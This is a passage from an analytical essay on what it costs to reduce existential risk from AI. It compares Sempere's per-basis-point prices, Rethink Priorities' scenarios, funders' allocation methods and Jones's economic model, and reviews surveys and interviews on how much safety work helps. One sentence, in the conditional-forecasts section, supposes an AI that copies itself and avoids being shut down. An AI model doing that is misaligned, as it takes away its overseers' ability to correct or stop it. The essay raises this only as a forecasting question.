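Sempere wanted a price so low that any funder should gladly pay it. He reasoned that it would be a good outcome if the people trying to reduce existential risk spent all their money and eliminated the risk. He put their total funds at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. A simulation over these ranges gives an average of about $5.4 million per basis point, ranging from $1.5 million to $13 million. As a rough check with middling values, dividing $6.7 billion by 14.5%, or 1,450 basis points, gives $4.6 million.

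In this calculation, a higher risk estimate lowers the price per basis point, because the same money has to remove more basis points. With $6.7 billion, the price per basis point is $2.2 million if the risk is 30%, $9.6 million if it is 7%, and $176 million if it is 0.38%, the superforecasters' estimate for AI. By this reasoning, a funder who becomes more worried about AI should demand more risk reduction for each dollar. That makes sense only if the extra risk is as easy to remove as the rest.

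The division also assumes that the money can eliminate all of the risk. In the running example, the world spends $10 billion and the risk falls from 20% to 15%. Dividing the $10 billion by the no-effort risk of 20% gives $5 million per basis point, and dividing it by the expected-path risk of 15% gives $6.7 million. But the money removes only 5 percentage points, so the average cost is $20 million per basis point, and the next basis point costs at least that much on all seven curves in the earlier table. Sempere's $5.4 million is a reasonable price at which to accept a project without hesitation, but a funder who refused everything more expensive might never spend most of the money.

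At the other extreme, Sempere estimated a price above which a funder should always refuse. He imagined a project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and cuts the risk from 100% to zero. With middling values, the project costs about $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion per basis point. He argues that a method that costs more than this couldn't solve the problem even if all of humanity worked on it, and is probably very wasteful.

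Sempere admits that a limit for humanity doesn't strictly apply to a small donor. The limit is also an average, and with diminishing returns the last basis points of even a sensible project can cost much more. Cotra's fallback project, the vaccine programme, exceeds the $3 billion at $20 billion and falls just inside the range, so it comes close to failing Sempere's test for gross inefficiency.

### What has the field achieved so far?

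Sempere's remaining estimate compares today's risk with what the risk would have been without the AI safety community. He prefers to start with the whole community because its effect is large enough to have intuitions about. One researcher's effect is a product of several small probabilities, and hardly anyone has intuitions about a number that small.

The inputs are:

- The community has lowered existential risk by 0.01% to 2% in absolute terms, or 1 to 200 basis points.
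- It has 300 to 10,000 members.
- Each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- They have worked for an average of 3 to 7 years so far.

Multiplying the last three gives the cost of the work so far, and dividing that by the gap gives the average cost per basis point. In the cheapest case, 300 people work for three years at $70,000 a year each. This costs $63 million and removes 200 basis points, at about $0.3 million per basis point. In the most expensive case, 10,000 people work for seven years at $150,000 a year each, which costs $10.5 billion and removes a single basis point. Sempere reports a narrower range, from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, presumably because his simulation rarely draws all the extremes together.

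His summary of the simulation gives three very different averages. The median cost is $27 million per basis point, and the mean cost is $94 billion. The mean number of basis points per million dollars is 0.136, which corresponds to $7.4 million per basis point. The averages differ because a few simulated communities achieve almost nothing, so their cost per basis point is extremely high.

A funder who wants to remove as much risk as possible in expectation should divide the cost by the average reduction, rather than average the prices. Suppose $100 million is equally likely to remove 10 basis points of risk or a hundredth of a basis point. The price per basis point is $10 million in the first case and $10 billion in the second, so the average price is about $5 billion. But the average reduction is about 5 basis points, which works out to about $20 million per basis point. Calculated this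 way, the past average in Sempere's model is $7.4 million per basis point.

Even so, $7.4 million is the average price of a basis point from past work, and a funder needs the price of future work. In the running example, the next basis point costs twice the average on the square-root curve and 4.6 times the average on the logarithmic one, which would make it about $15 million or $34 million. The true factor could be larger, because Sempere's gap covers only the work done so far, while a new grant also adds to whatever others will do in the future. It could also be smaller, if early work made later work more productive.

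Sempere gets part of the way from the average value of past spending to the value of the next dollar by choosing a particular place to spend it. He thinks most of the community's impact may come from a few exceptional people, and that the MATS training programme selects for such people. Money for MATS should then do at least as well as the community's average. This is plausible, but good selection only makes MATS better than other projects funded at the same time. The next dollar to MATS could still do less good than the average dollar the field spent years ago.

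The estimate also leaves out any harm the community has done. Sempere notes that the wider movement helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warnings about powerful AI may have attracted people who just wanted to build it. If the community has so far raised the risk on net, it has no positive price per basis point of risk reduction.

SoGive's editors doubted all four inputs. They suspected that the community had removed more risk than Sempere assumed, with fewer people and shorter careers, which would make each basis point cheaper. They also suspected that each person cost more, which would make it more expensive. The reduction in risk has the widest range of the four inputs, and Sempere capped it at 2% because higher figures seemed clearly too high to him. The logarithmic model in the microdooms post implied that the first 350 people had already removed about 10 percentage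 points, five times Sempere's limit. A funder who used that post's estimate of the reduction would get a much lower price, even with no new information about any project.

### Rethink Priorities' scenarios

In a 2023 report, the research organisation Rethink Priorities worked in the other direction. It set out twelve scenarios for a $100 million project to reduce existential risk and judged how plausible each was. Each scenario specifies how likely the project is to have any effect, how likely that effect is to be good, and how large it is. The report gives the expected results in basis points per billion dollars, and the table also converts these into prices.

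| Scenarios | Expected basis points per $1 billion | Cost per basis point | Rethink Priorities' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.15–0.8 | $1.3–6.7 billion | Conservative |
| 4–5 | 1.5–1.6 | $630–670 million | Plausible, less conservative |
| 6–9 | 3.2–7.2 | $140–310 million | Possible, not conservative |
| 10–12 | 55–567 | $1.8–18 million | Implausible |

Zhang's $100 million to $1 billion covers the scenarios in the two middle rows. Sempere's $5.4 million falls in the bottom row, as does his $7.4 million estimate for what the community has already achieved. Rethink Priorities thinks no project is likely to achieve the results in that row soon. Unless early AI safety work reduced risk far more cheaply than later projects can, either Sempere or Rethink Priorities is badly wrong about how much risk money can remove.

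The report also gives a more careful global health price. It counts everyone who will live in the next 120 to 180 years but no one later, and includes the benefit of preventing smaller catastrophes. At this price, a project that removes 1.5 basis points of risk per billion dollars does about ten times as much good per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation. A project that costs roughly $6 billion per basis point does about as much good per dollar as the foundation. Rethink Priorities treats any difference smaller than tenfold as inconclusive, so only projects that cost less than about $670 million per basis point are clearly better than the foundation by its standard.

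Rethink Priorities also built a software tool for comparing charities across causes. Sempere reports that its default settings for a very large AI project assume that $8 billion to $20 billion would reduce existential risk by 0.6%, and converts this to between $1.6 million and $4 million per basis point. This conversion is wrong because 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points. The correct price is between $130 million and $330 million per basis point, about 80 times higher. The correction moves the project from the implausible row of the table to the row above it.

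The price may be higher still, because the 0.6% may not be an absolute reduction. Rethink Priorities explains in its introduction to the tool that the tool measures effectiveness by the proportional cut in yearly risk. If the 0.6% is a share of the risk and the risk is 10%, the project removes only 6 basis points, at $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion each.

The tool is meant to show how assumptions affect results, and its makers warn against using it for definitive comparisons. In the model, AI projects can backfire as well as succeed. When it includes a very long future, the average benefit can switch between positive and negative from one run to the next, even with 150,000 simulations in each, and it stabilizes only after billions. A single price taken from a model like this hides most of the information about how the result depends on the assumptions.

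### How funders decide in practice

Few grants for AI safety seem to depend on an explicit cost per basis point. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy used quantitative estimates far more in its work on present-day problems than in its work on the long-term future. Sempere thinks most evaluators in the field rely on expert intuition and an implicit bar. He doesn't recommend the usual alternative, a checklist that adds up points, because a project with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as valuable.

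The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises donors on grants for reducing existential risk, compares projects at the margin without using basis points. For each applicant, its evaluators draw a marginal value function, a curve that shows the value of each additional dollar. Software then uses the curves to divide the money.

Suppose an evaluator thinks the first dollar to group A removes risk at a rate of 10 basis points per billion dollars, and the first dollar to group B at a rate of 6. Each rate falls in a straight line, reaching zero when that group has received $2 million. With $2 million to give, the best split is $1.25 million for A and $0.75 million for B, because the last dollar to each then removes risk at the same rate, 3.75 basis points per billion. That rate is the funding bar, equivalent to $267 million per basis point. The bar follows from the budget and the two curves,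 so nobody has to choose it in advance. With $3 million to give, the bar would loosen to $533 million per basis point.

The evaluator can divide the money this way without knowing the absolute values. If both curves were ten times too high, the groups would receive the same amounts. The error would matter only if somebody compared these grants with malaria nets, or with saving the money for another year. The method therefore suits a fund that has already decided how much to spend on existential risk.

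The Long-Term Future Fund has explained its funding bar by describing the kinds of grants it would make at different budgets. Readers can then judge whether the next grants on the list deserve their money. Sempere considered using the fund as a benchmark for other projects but decided against it because its returns diminish fairly steeply, so the value of its marginal grant changes with the level of donations. He also thought a charity evaluator could do better than a fund that spends about an hour on each grant.

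A fund that Rethink Priorities launched in 2026 applies similar reasoning across causes. It estimates how much good a marginal dollar does now in each of several charitable funds, and how quickly that declines as the fund receives more money. Fund managers and outside experts help make these estimates. The published allocation assumes a total of $200 million, and each fund's share could change if the total were different.

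Coefficient Giving expected to make around $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 with money from its main donor, Good Ventures. In a recruitment post that May, it said its main constraint was a shortage of staff to investigate grants. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that person, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

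A commenter who has worked as a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. The commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and noted that the fund's evaluators move millions of dollars after a month or two of work. The commenter argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if that kind of grantmaking works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop if it doesn't.

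In its reply, Coefficient Giving gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have room for more money. Some organisations want a wider range of donors, and others are waiting for the foundation's staff to review them. Some could do good with more money, but not enough to clear the foundation's "ROI bar on the current margin". The foundation also wants its new staff to spend much of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting people to start organisations that fill them, which takes far more time per dollar granted than answering applications.

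The post doesn't state the bar in basis points or any other unit, but it does show that a bar in dollars alone would be incomplete for a foundation with more money than staff. Suppose two grants each cost $10 million and remove a tenth of a basis point, but one takes a week to investigate and the other takes six months. Both cost $100 million per basis point, but a grantmaker could have made many other grants in the time the second one takes. Zhang made a similar point about very small projects. A $100,000 grant that removes a thousandth of a basis point also costs $100 million per basis point, but the work of finding and checking it can easily cancel out the benefit.

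## What does an explicit economic model do with the no-effort risk?

A funder's price per basis point is a judgement about particular projects. Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much a whole country should spend to reduce AI's existential risk. His model has separate parameters for the no-effort risk and for how effectively spending reduces it, so we can change one and hold the other fixed.

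### The risk curve and the spending rule

Jones's risk curve is

R(x) = R(0) × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−ax)]

Here x is the share of income that people spend on safety, φ is the removable share of the risk, and a sets how quickly spending reduces the risk. The bracket equals 1 with no spending and approaches 1 − φ as spending grows without limit. The risk therefore declines exponentially towards a floor, like two of the seven curves in the earlier table.

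In the model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption and safety work for about ten years. AI then either kills everyone or doesn't, and a survivor enjoys the rest of their life, which has a discounted value of V. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − R(x)) × V

where u is the satisfaction they get from consumption. Spending slightly more on safety costs them u′(y − x) in lost consumption and gains them −R′(x) × V in extra chance of survival. At the best level of spending the two are equal:

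u′(y − x) = −R′(x) × V

The slope of Jones's curve is −R′(x) = a × φ × R(0) × e^(−ax). Substituting this and rearranging gives

e^(ax) = a × φ × R(0) × V / u′(y − x)

The last fraction is the monetary value of a life. As x rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, because the less people have left to consume, the more they mind giving up. So there is at most one solution. If the right side is below 1 when x is zero, it is best to spend nothing.

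This condition depends on the no-effort risk and the removable share only through their product, φ × R(0), which is the number of percentage points of risk that spending could remove. A 1% risk that is half removable therefore justifies the same spending as a 50% risk of which a hundredth is removable.

Jones also writes the condition in a form that makes tractability visible:

s / (1 − s) = elasticity × R(x) × value of life

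Here s is the share of GDP spent, the value of life is measured in years of consumption, and the elasticity is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%. His cautious first guess is 1.8% of GDP, the product of an elasticity of 0.01, a 1% risk and 180 years of consumption. An elasticity of 0.01 means doubling spending removes about 0.7% of the risk, slightly less than Wiblin assumed for 80,000 Hours.

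### Calibration and results

Jones treats half of his 1% no-effort risk as removable and assumes that spending a year's entire GDP would eliminate half of that part, lowering the total risk to 0.75%. He values a life at $10 million, which is 180 times an American's annual consumption of $56,000. The typical person will be ten years older when the risk arrives, and adjusting for this, along with some discounting, lowers the ratio to about 120.

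With these inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| No-effort risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| No-effort risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Four-fifths of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
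| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Future generations also count, to a modest extent | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Doubling the risk raises the best budget by less than half, while reducing the share of the risk that spending can remove from a half to a fifth cuts it by almost two-thirds. As spending becomes more effective, the best budget rises and then falls, because very effective spending needs less money to remove the removable risk. The best budget is therefore a poor measure of what the next dollar achieves.

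Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. The no-effort risk ranged from 0–2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0–100%, and the fraction of that removable part that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0–99%. He also varied the value of life and the time until the danger. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third. When he let the no-effort risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 13%.

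A government can't use the 8.1% directly, because it has to choose one budget before it knows which run resembles reality, and the average of the best budgets for each run generally isn't the best single budget. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give the exact number but that it was far above current spending.

### When the best amount is zero

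Jones gives a simple approximate test for when to spend nothing:

ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, in years of GDP. At the baseline, W is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6. The product ξ × T × W is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile.

Suppose that only a tenth of the risk is removable, instead of half as in the baseline. W falls to 0.12 and the product to 0.6, so the best budget is zero, although the no-effort risk is still 1%. Without the approximation, the best budget is zero once the removable share drops below about 12%. By contrast, a no-effort risk of 0.5%, half of it removable, justifies spending 8.3% of GDP.

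### Over a trillion dollars per basis point

Gilson puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion, so a full year's GDP is about $31 trillion. In Jones's calibration, spending that much removes 25 basis points of risk, at an average of $1.24 trillion each. The first basis point costs less, about $900 billion, because risk falls fastest at the start of spending.

Jones's average price is more than a thousand times the top of Zhang's range for funders, which was $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. Coefficient Giving expected to grant about $1 billion for AI in 2026. That would remove about a thousandth of a basis point at the start of Jones's curve, compared with ten basis points at the bottom of Zhang's range.

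Jones's price also looks too high to be consistent with his own conclusion. At $10 million a life, removing a basis point of risk is worth $340 billion to the 340 million people in the United States. Paying $900 billion for it would therefore not be worthwhile, yet the baseline policy buys 33 basis points at even higher prices.

### How the model charges for ten years of spending

The contradiction comes from how the model counts costs. In the March 2025 version, Jones treats x as a share of all the income in a ten-year period, so one year's GDP is x = 0.1. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years therefore uses 1.58 years of GDP, and the risk falls accordingly. But he values a life at about 120 times *one* year's consumption and compares it with the loss of 15.8% of one year's consumption, so the calculation includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year.

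We can check this without solving the model. By Jones's figures, eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth 0.6 years of GDP. The baseline policy costs 1.58 years of GDP and eliminates only two-thirds of that risk. In dollars, the country would spend about $49 trillion on a reduction worth about $11 trillion.

The result fails even if the spending is a "one-time investment", as Jones calls it in his slides. Spending 15.8% of a single year's GDP would remove only about 5 basis points of risk instead of 33, and would still cost more than it was worth. His rougher calculation, repeated in the abstract of the published chapter, does spread the cost properly. To avoid a 1% risk, a person would pay $100,000, which is slightly more than a year of GDP per head, or about 5% a year over two decades. That figure still has to be adjusted for how well the spending works.

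Jones's January 2025 draft has the same equations. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, still reports a baseline of around 16% for the published chapter, so the chapter very probably accounts for the cost of spending in the same way.

Charging for all ten years has the same effect on the condition as dividing the value of life by ten. At the baseline, the first dollar then returns about 42 cents, and the best budget is zero. The best budget is also zero or nearly zero in every other row of the table except the last, where it is about 5% of GDP. By a rough calculation, the share of simulations in which the best budget is zero would rise from a third to more than four-fifths.

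With the other baseline inputs unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile again if the no-effort risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best budget is 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. Those two risk levels are the median answers in the survey that Jones cites, so someone who trusts the survey more than his conservative 1%, and treats its answers as no-effort risks, can still accept his headline figure.

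The case for more spending also holds if reducing risk is cheaper. Suppose the no-effort risk is 1%, half of it can be removed, and the first basis point costs $1 billion, the top of Zhang's range. The United States should then spend about $290 billion in total, or roughly 0.1% of GDP a year for ten years, which is still far more than it spends now. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the far future.

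### Where the disagreement lies

Jones's 1% is a low estimate of the risk, but Greenblatt's 45% for roughly today's world is only 45 times higher. Estimates of the price of reducing risk by a basis point differ by a factor of a thousand or more, because of different beliefs about how much spending can achieve. Jones had little evidence on this. He used one half for both the share of the risk that can be removed and the effect of spending a year's GDP, and tried almost every possible value of each in the simulations.

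Part of the gap may come from the scale of spending. Funders estimate what the next few million or billion dollars will do, while Jones's parameter describes the effect of $31 trillion. The first billion could easily be a thousand times as productive as the average billion. Jones's curve rules this out because it is almost straight over the first trillion dollars. Anyone who believes both prices needs a curve that is much steeper near the start.

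Spending could also increase the risk, which Jones's formula doesn't allow for. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked what Jones assumed about risk reduction per dollar, and worried that a government could do more harm by spending $100 billion a year than by spending nothing. The commenter pointed out that many people who work on AI risk already accuse one another of increasing it.

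### What would the money buy?

The economist Danial Lashkari discussed the paper at the conference where Jones presented it. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he praises it for tackling an important question with so little data, but doubts the comparison with COVID-19 that motivates it. The pandemic's deaths were visible and the costs of prevention were well defined, whereas it is less clear what the investment would consist of for AI. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison, although its probabilities are easier to predict and its catastrophes more concrete. The United States spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on mitigating and preventing climate change.

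He also questions the survey behind the risk estimate, because people handle small probabilities badly and the wording of a question affects their answers. Some critics think the survey's questions assume a "doomer" perspective. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises the more basic objection that work such as Jones's takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. These objections are reasons to doubt R(0) but don't bear directly on the slope.

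Lashkari's point about the available choices is relevant here. Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway and that society decides only how much to spend on safety. But most of the mitigation proposals Lashkari looked at would also affect how fast AI develops. A rule that delays a dangerous model loses benefits as well as money, and may reduce risk without much spending. A curve of risk against spending doesn't describe such a policy well.

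When the probabilities themselves are unknown, a cautious planner might choose the policy that does best in the worst plausible case. Lashkari raises this possibility without saying whether it would raise or lower spending. It would not necessarily raise spending, because the worst case might be a world where the risk is high and the money achieves nothing.

Lashkari's last concern is that Jones's model leaves out learning. In the model, people choose a budget once and then find out whether they survive. In practice, a government could start with a small programme, see whether it works, and expand or stop it. Early spending would then have the extra benefit of helping to show how steep the curve is.

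Judith Chevalier, another discussant, accepts that society should invest significantly but asks whether it would. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks at what the United States spends to prevent asteroid strikes. She guesses that about $3 billion has reduced the chance of losing the American population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of Jones's benchmark, and $25 billion per basis point of risk reduction, which is well above Zhang's range and far below Jones's price.

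Chevalier sees two likely reasons for such low spending. Voters find it hard to judge small probabilities, and each country can rely on others to pay, since a deflected asteroid spares everyone. She expects both problems to be worse for AI. If the United States slowed its own AI development, other countries might speed up theirs, which would cancel part of the reduction in risk.

### Later models

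In the 2026 version of their paper, Growiec and Prettner ask how large a one-off extinction risk a planner acting for all of humanity would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. If AI would raise growth to 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3%, the answer depends mainly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. The planner would accept a risk of at most 0.28% under the kind of preferences Growiec and Prettner favor, but up to 45% if satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption.

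They also find that the planner would pay a great deal to avoid the risk, and conclude that the world invests far too little in safety. Their finding shows that eliminating the risk is worth a lot. Whether more investment is worthwhile also depends on how much risk it would remove, which Jones at least tries to model.

Other models deal with Lashkari's point that safety and speed are linked. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between getting to advanced AI first and making it safe. With a fixed pool of resources, more competitors means more spending on speed and a higher risk. Giving each company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the number of companies is above or below a critical level. The effect of an extra dollar therefore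 depends on who receives it and how many rivals they have.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) measures the resources devoted to safety in computing power instead of dollars. A lab starts with 50% of its computing power on making AI more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI advances from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts. The lab can free up computing power for safety by giving customers less service or by slowing capability research. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world to each level for longer and delays the benefits of the finished technology.

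The cheaper source depends mostly on how much of the research computing power could serve customers once the AI is finished. In Gan's baseline, customers are the cheaper source if they can use all of it. Gan also finds that the lab should do more of the extra safety work early, because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger. Jones's model can't represent this because it has only one period.

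Gan's main policy takes away 11.5% of the services that customers would have received during the 18 months. If the risk at full speed is 75%, the policy lowers it to 51%. If the risk is 25%, the policy lowers it to 14%. The same cut in services reduces the risk by 24 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second, because Gan assumes that safety knowledge reduces the danger by the same proportion in both. The choice between taking the extra computing power from customers and taking it from capability research is also the same in both cases. Neither starting figure is a no-effort risk, since the lab already spends 5% on safety.

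## What evidence is there on how much safety work lowers the risk?

Each of these models relies on a judgement about how fast risk falls as safety work grows. Jones tried almost every possible value, Gan assumed that safety knowledge always cuts the danger by the same proportion, and Wiblin chose 1% per doubling but admitted that nobody knew how fast progress would be. The evidence for checking such figures is mostly researchers' opinions, along with counts of researchers and their output.

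### Where "5–10% per doubling" comes from

The 5% per doubling in the student's career calculator comes from a reader's comment on Jordan Taylor's 2022 model, which mentioned 5–10%. In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, the student says nobody has measured the effect and that for now the only option is to make up a number.

The reader hadn't measured the 5–10% figure either, and didn't really offer it as an estimate. The reader advised Taylor to spread the chance that research makes the difference across several doublings of effort, and remarked that Taylor's results might then be only a bit smaller if we thought the next doubling was worth a relative reduction of 5–10%. Four years later, this hypothetical figure had become a default setting.

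The student also doesn't always use the figure as the reader intended. The reader meant doublings of all the work the field has ever done, adjusted for quality. The student's calculator uses that definition, but elsewhere the student writes of doubling the number of researchers. Doubling the staff for a year or two, like doubling a single year's budget, falls far short of doubling the cumulative total.

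A figure per doubling implies a total effect for the field, which may be easier to judge. The calculator puts the field's total work at about 15,000 researcher-years, or almost 14 doublings of a single researcher-year. If each doubling removes 5% of the remaining risk, the whole field removes about half of the risk there would be with no safety work. At 10% per doubling it removes 77%, and at Wiblin's 1% it removes 13%. Someone who doesn't believe that 15,000 researcher-years would halve the risk would need to choose a figure below 5%, or assume that the first several doublings achieved nothing.

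### Asking researchers about the gap

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and received 44 replies. He first asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically worse than it might have been because too little technical safety research was done. He then asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically worse because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The mean answers were about 30% for the first question and about 40% for the second, and the medians were 20% and 30%.

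Bensinger explained that, for "enough research", respondents should imagine ten thousand top researchers, well managed and coordinated, who get 200 years to work on the problem before anyone builds advanced AI. The first question is therefore about the difference between the risk on the expected path and the risk after an enormous research effort, whereas most surveys measure only the level of risk.

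We can use the answers to estimate roughly how much each doubling of research lowers the risk. Ten thousand people working for 200 years would do 2 million researcher-years of work, which is about 130 times the calculator's total for the field, or seven doublings. If we treat the first answer as the part of the second that research could remove, the means imply that this effort would cut the risk from 40% to 10%, or by 18% per doubling. The medians imply a cut from 30% to 10%, or 14% per doubling.

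Both figures are well above the calculator's 5%, but they deserve little weight. Some respondents gave a higher answer to the first question than to the second, so they can't have thought of the first as part of the second. The imagined researchers are also better chosen and better organised than those in any real field. Most importantly for a donor, 14–18% is an average over seven doublings, and the survey can't show how the reduction is divided among them. If alignment requires a long research programme, the early doublings may remove almost none of the risk.

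The individual answers are more informative than the averages. One respondent put the risk from AI systems that don't do what people intended at 90%, but the risk from too little research at only 20%. This person considered research necessary but far from sufficient. Another gave 30% and 25%, reasoning that a civilisation willing to pause for such a huge project could remove most of the danger. So the more pessimistic respondent thought research could remove less risk. Others worried that companies would ignore the results. One would be much more optimistic if the ten thousand researchers built the AI themselves than if they handed a blueprint to someone else.

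*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) describes another survey, sent in August 2020 to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. One of the organisers later posted the answers to two questions that together come very close to what a funder wants to know. The researchers gave a mean probability of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, with a median of 10%. They gave a mean of 32% and a median of 25% if AI safety and governance were to receive no further money or work from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality, the overlapping movements that care most about this risk.

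The gap between the means is 9 percentage points. It measures what these movements will add to everyone else's efforts from now on, so it is more useful to them than a comparison with R(0). If they spent a hypothetical $10 billion, the average cost would be about $11 million per basis point. The next basis point would cost more if returns diminish.

We can also compare these answers with the 5–10% figure. A fall from 32% to 23% removes 28% of the risk. That takes about three doublings of effort if each removes 10% of the remaining risk, or six and a half if each removes 5%, so the movements' future work would have to multiply the world's total effort by between 9 and 87. Nine is plausible for a young field, but 87 would mean that hardly anyone else contributes. The medians fall by 60%, which would require an increase of more than 400-fold even at 10% per doubling. So either the typical respondent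 believed that each doubling removes much more of the risk, or the two medians come from different respondents.

The levels of these estimates clearly depend on details of the survey. Clarke and colleagues covered a wider range of AI disasters than Bensinger's second question did, including misuse, yet their mean estimate was 23% and his was 40%. Bensinger pointed out that their form offered fourteen possible answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which might have suggested to respondents that low answers were normal. MIRI staff, who tend to be pessimistic, were also a larger share of his sample.

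Some of these biases should cancel when the same people answer two questions in the same format. But a bias about how useful safety work is won't cancel, and there is good reason to suspect one, because people who think the work is useless mostly don't do it for a living and so neither survey reached many of them.

### Two interviews

Interviews cover fewer people but show their reasoning. *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview from AI Impacts' series on whether AI will be safe by default, explains why Christiano thought safety work was worthwhile. He guessed that alignment failures make the future about 10% worse in expectation. He thought that understanding the problem really well in advance might cut that to 5%, and that a marginal person could easily account for a thousandth of the improvement. That comes to 1/20,000 of the future's expected value per person, or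 half a basis point.

The thousandth seems to come from dividing the work equally. Later in the interview, Christiano described a thousand full-time people halving the risk in 20 years. Each person's equal share of that reduction is a thousandth, so his "marginal" person is an average one. He also warned that he had made up all his numbers and would give different ones if asked again.

He did have an argument that more safety work would lower the risk fairly steeply. He said that if we generate algorithms problems at random, many turn out to be impossible, and most of the others take between a year and a century of effort. Clean problems that are solvable but need a gigantic effort are rare. That suggests alignment may be easier than it looks, in which case a modest field could solve it. But another person still might not help much, since the existing researchers might solve an easy problem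 without them.

In the same month, Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI wouldn't wipe out humanity, even with no additional intervention from longtermists. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) limits this estimate to the danger from AI systems that work against people in pursuit of their own goals, and Shah called the number extremely rough. If the estimate is right, additional work by longtermists could lower that risk by at most about 10 percentage points, but the estimate doesn't show how much of that reduction they could achieve.

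Shah's main reason for optimism was that AI would improve gradually, so ordinary AI researchers would notice problems and fix them properly. If AI instead went from below human level to far above it in a week, he would put the chance of doom at perhaps 70%, though he trusted that number even less. By the time Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025, Shah was running the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, and he still expected people to see problems coming. A donor who shares this view should expect companies to do much of the necessary work anyway, and would look for problems that companies have little reason to fix.

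### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters can also estimate the risk under different conditions, as Greenblatt and Kokotajlo did for different political futures. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a more systematic exercise from April and May 2023, in which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them argue for eight weeks. The median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

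The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group that an AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this happened would, in expectation, close only about 5% of the disagreement. These forecasts depend on news about how dangerous AI is and don't hold the amount of safety work fixed, so they can't show how much more safety work would lower the risk.

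Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. This bears on the slope because they evidently believed that a stronger response makes catastrophe less likely. We can't tell how much of the five-point fall in the median was due to the extra attention, or what that attention would have cost to buy.

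Making the forecasts conditional on safety spending could easily make spending look harmful when it helps. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. If it's dangerous, the risk is 20% with low spending and 15% with high spending. If it's fairly safe, the risk is 2% with low spending and 1% with high spending. Governments respond to warning signs, so they spend a lot in 80% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the safe ones. A perfectly accurate forecaster would then put the risk at 12.2% if spending is high and 5.6% if it is low. Spending appears to more than double the risk, although it reduces the risk in both cases.

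To isolate the causal effect of safety funding, we can ask how the risk would change if the field received money for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as a $10 billion bequest from a billionaire with no special knowledge of AI. Nobody can score the answers, though, because we will only ever see what happens with the money or what happens without it.

### Counting researchers and their output

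It is easier to measure what safety funding produces. The calculator counts a newcomer's contribution in researcher-years, adjusted for productivity, and the MATS training programme can count applicants and the researchers who find work afterwards. The effect of a dollar on risk is then

researcher-years per dollar × risk removed per researcher-year

Good records can pin down the first factor. They can't say anything about the second.

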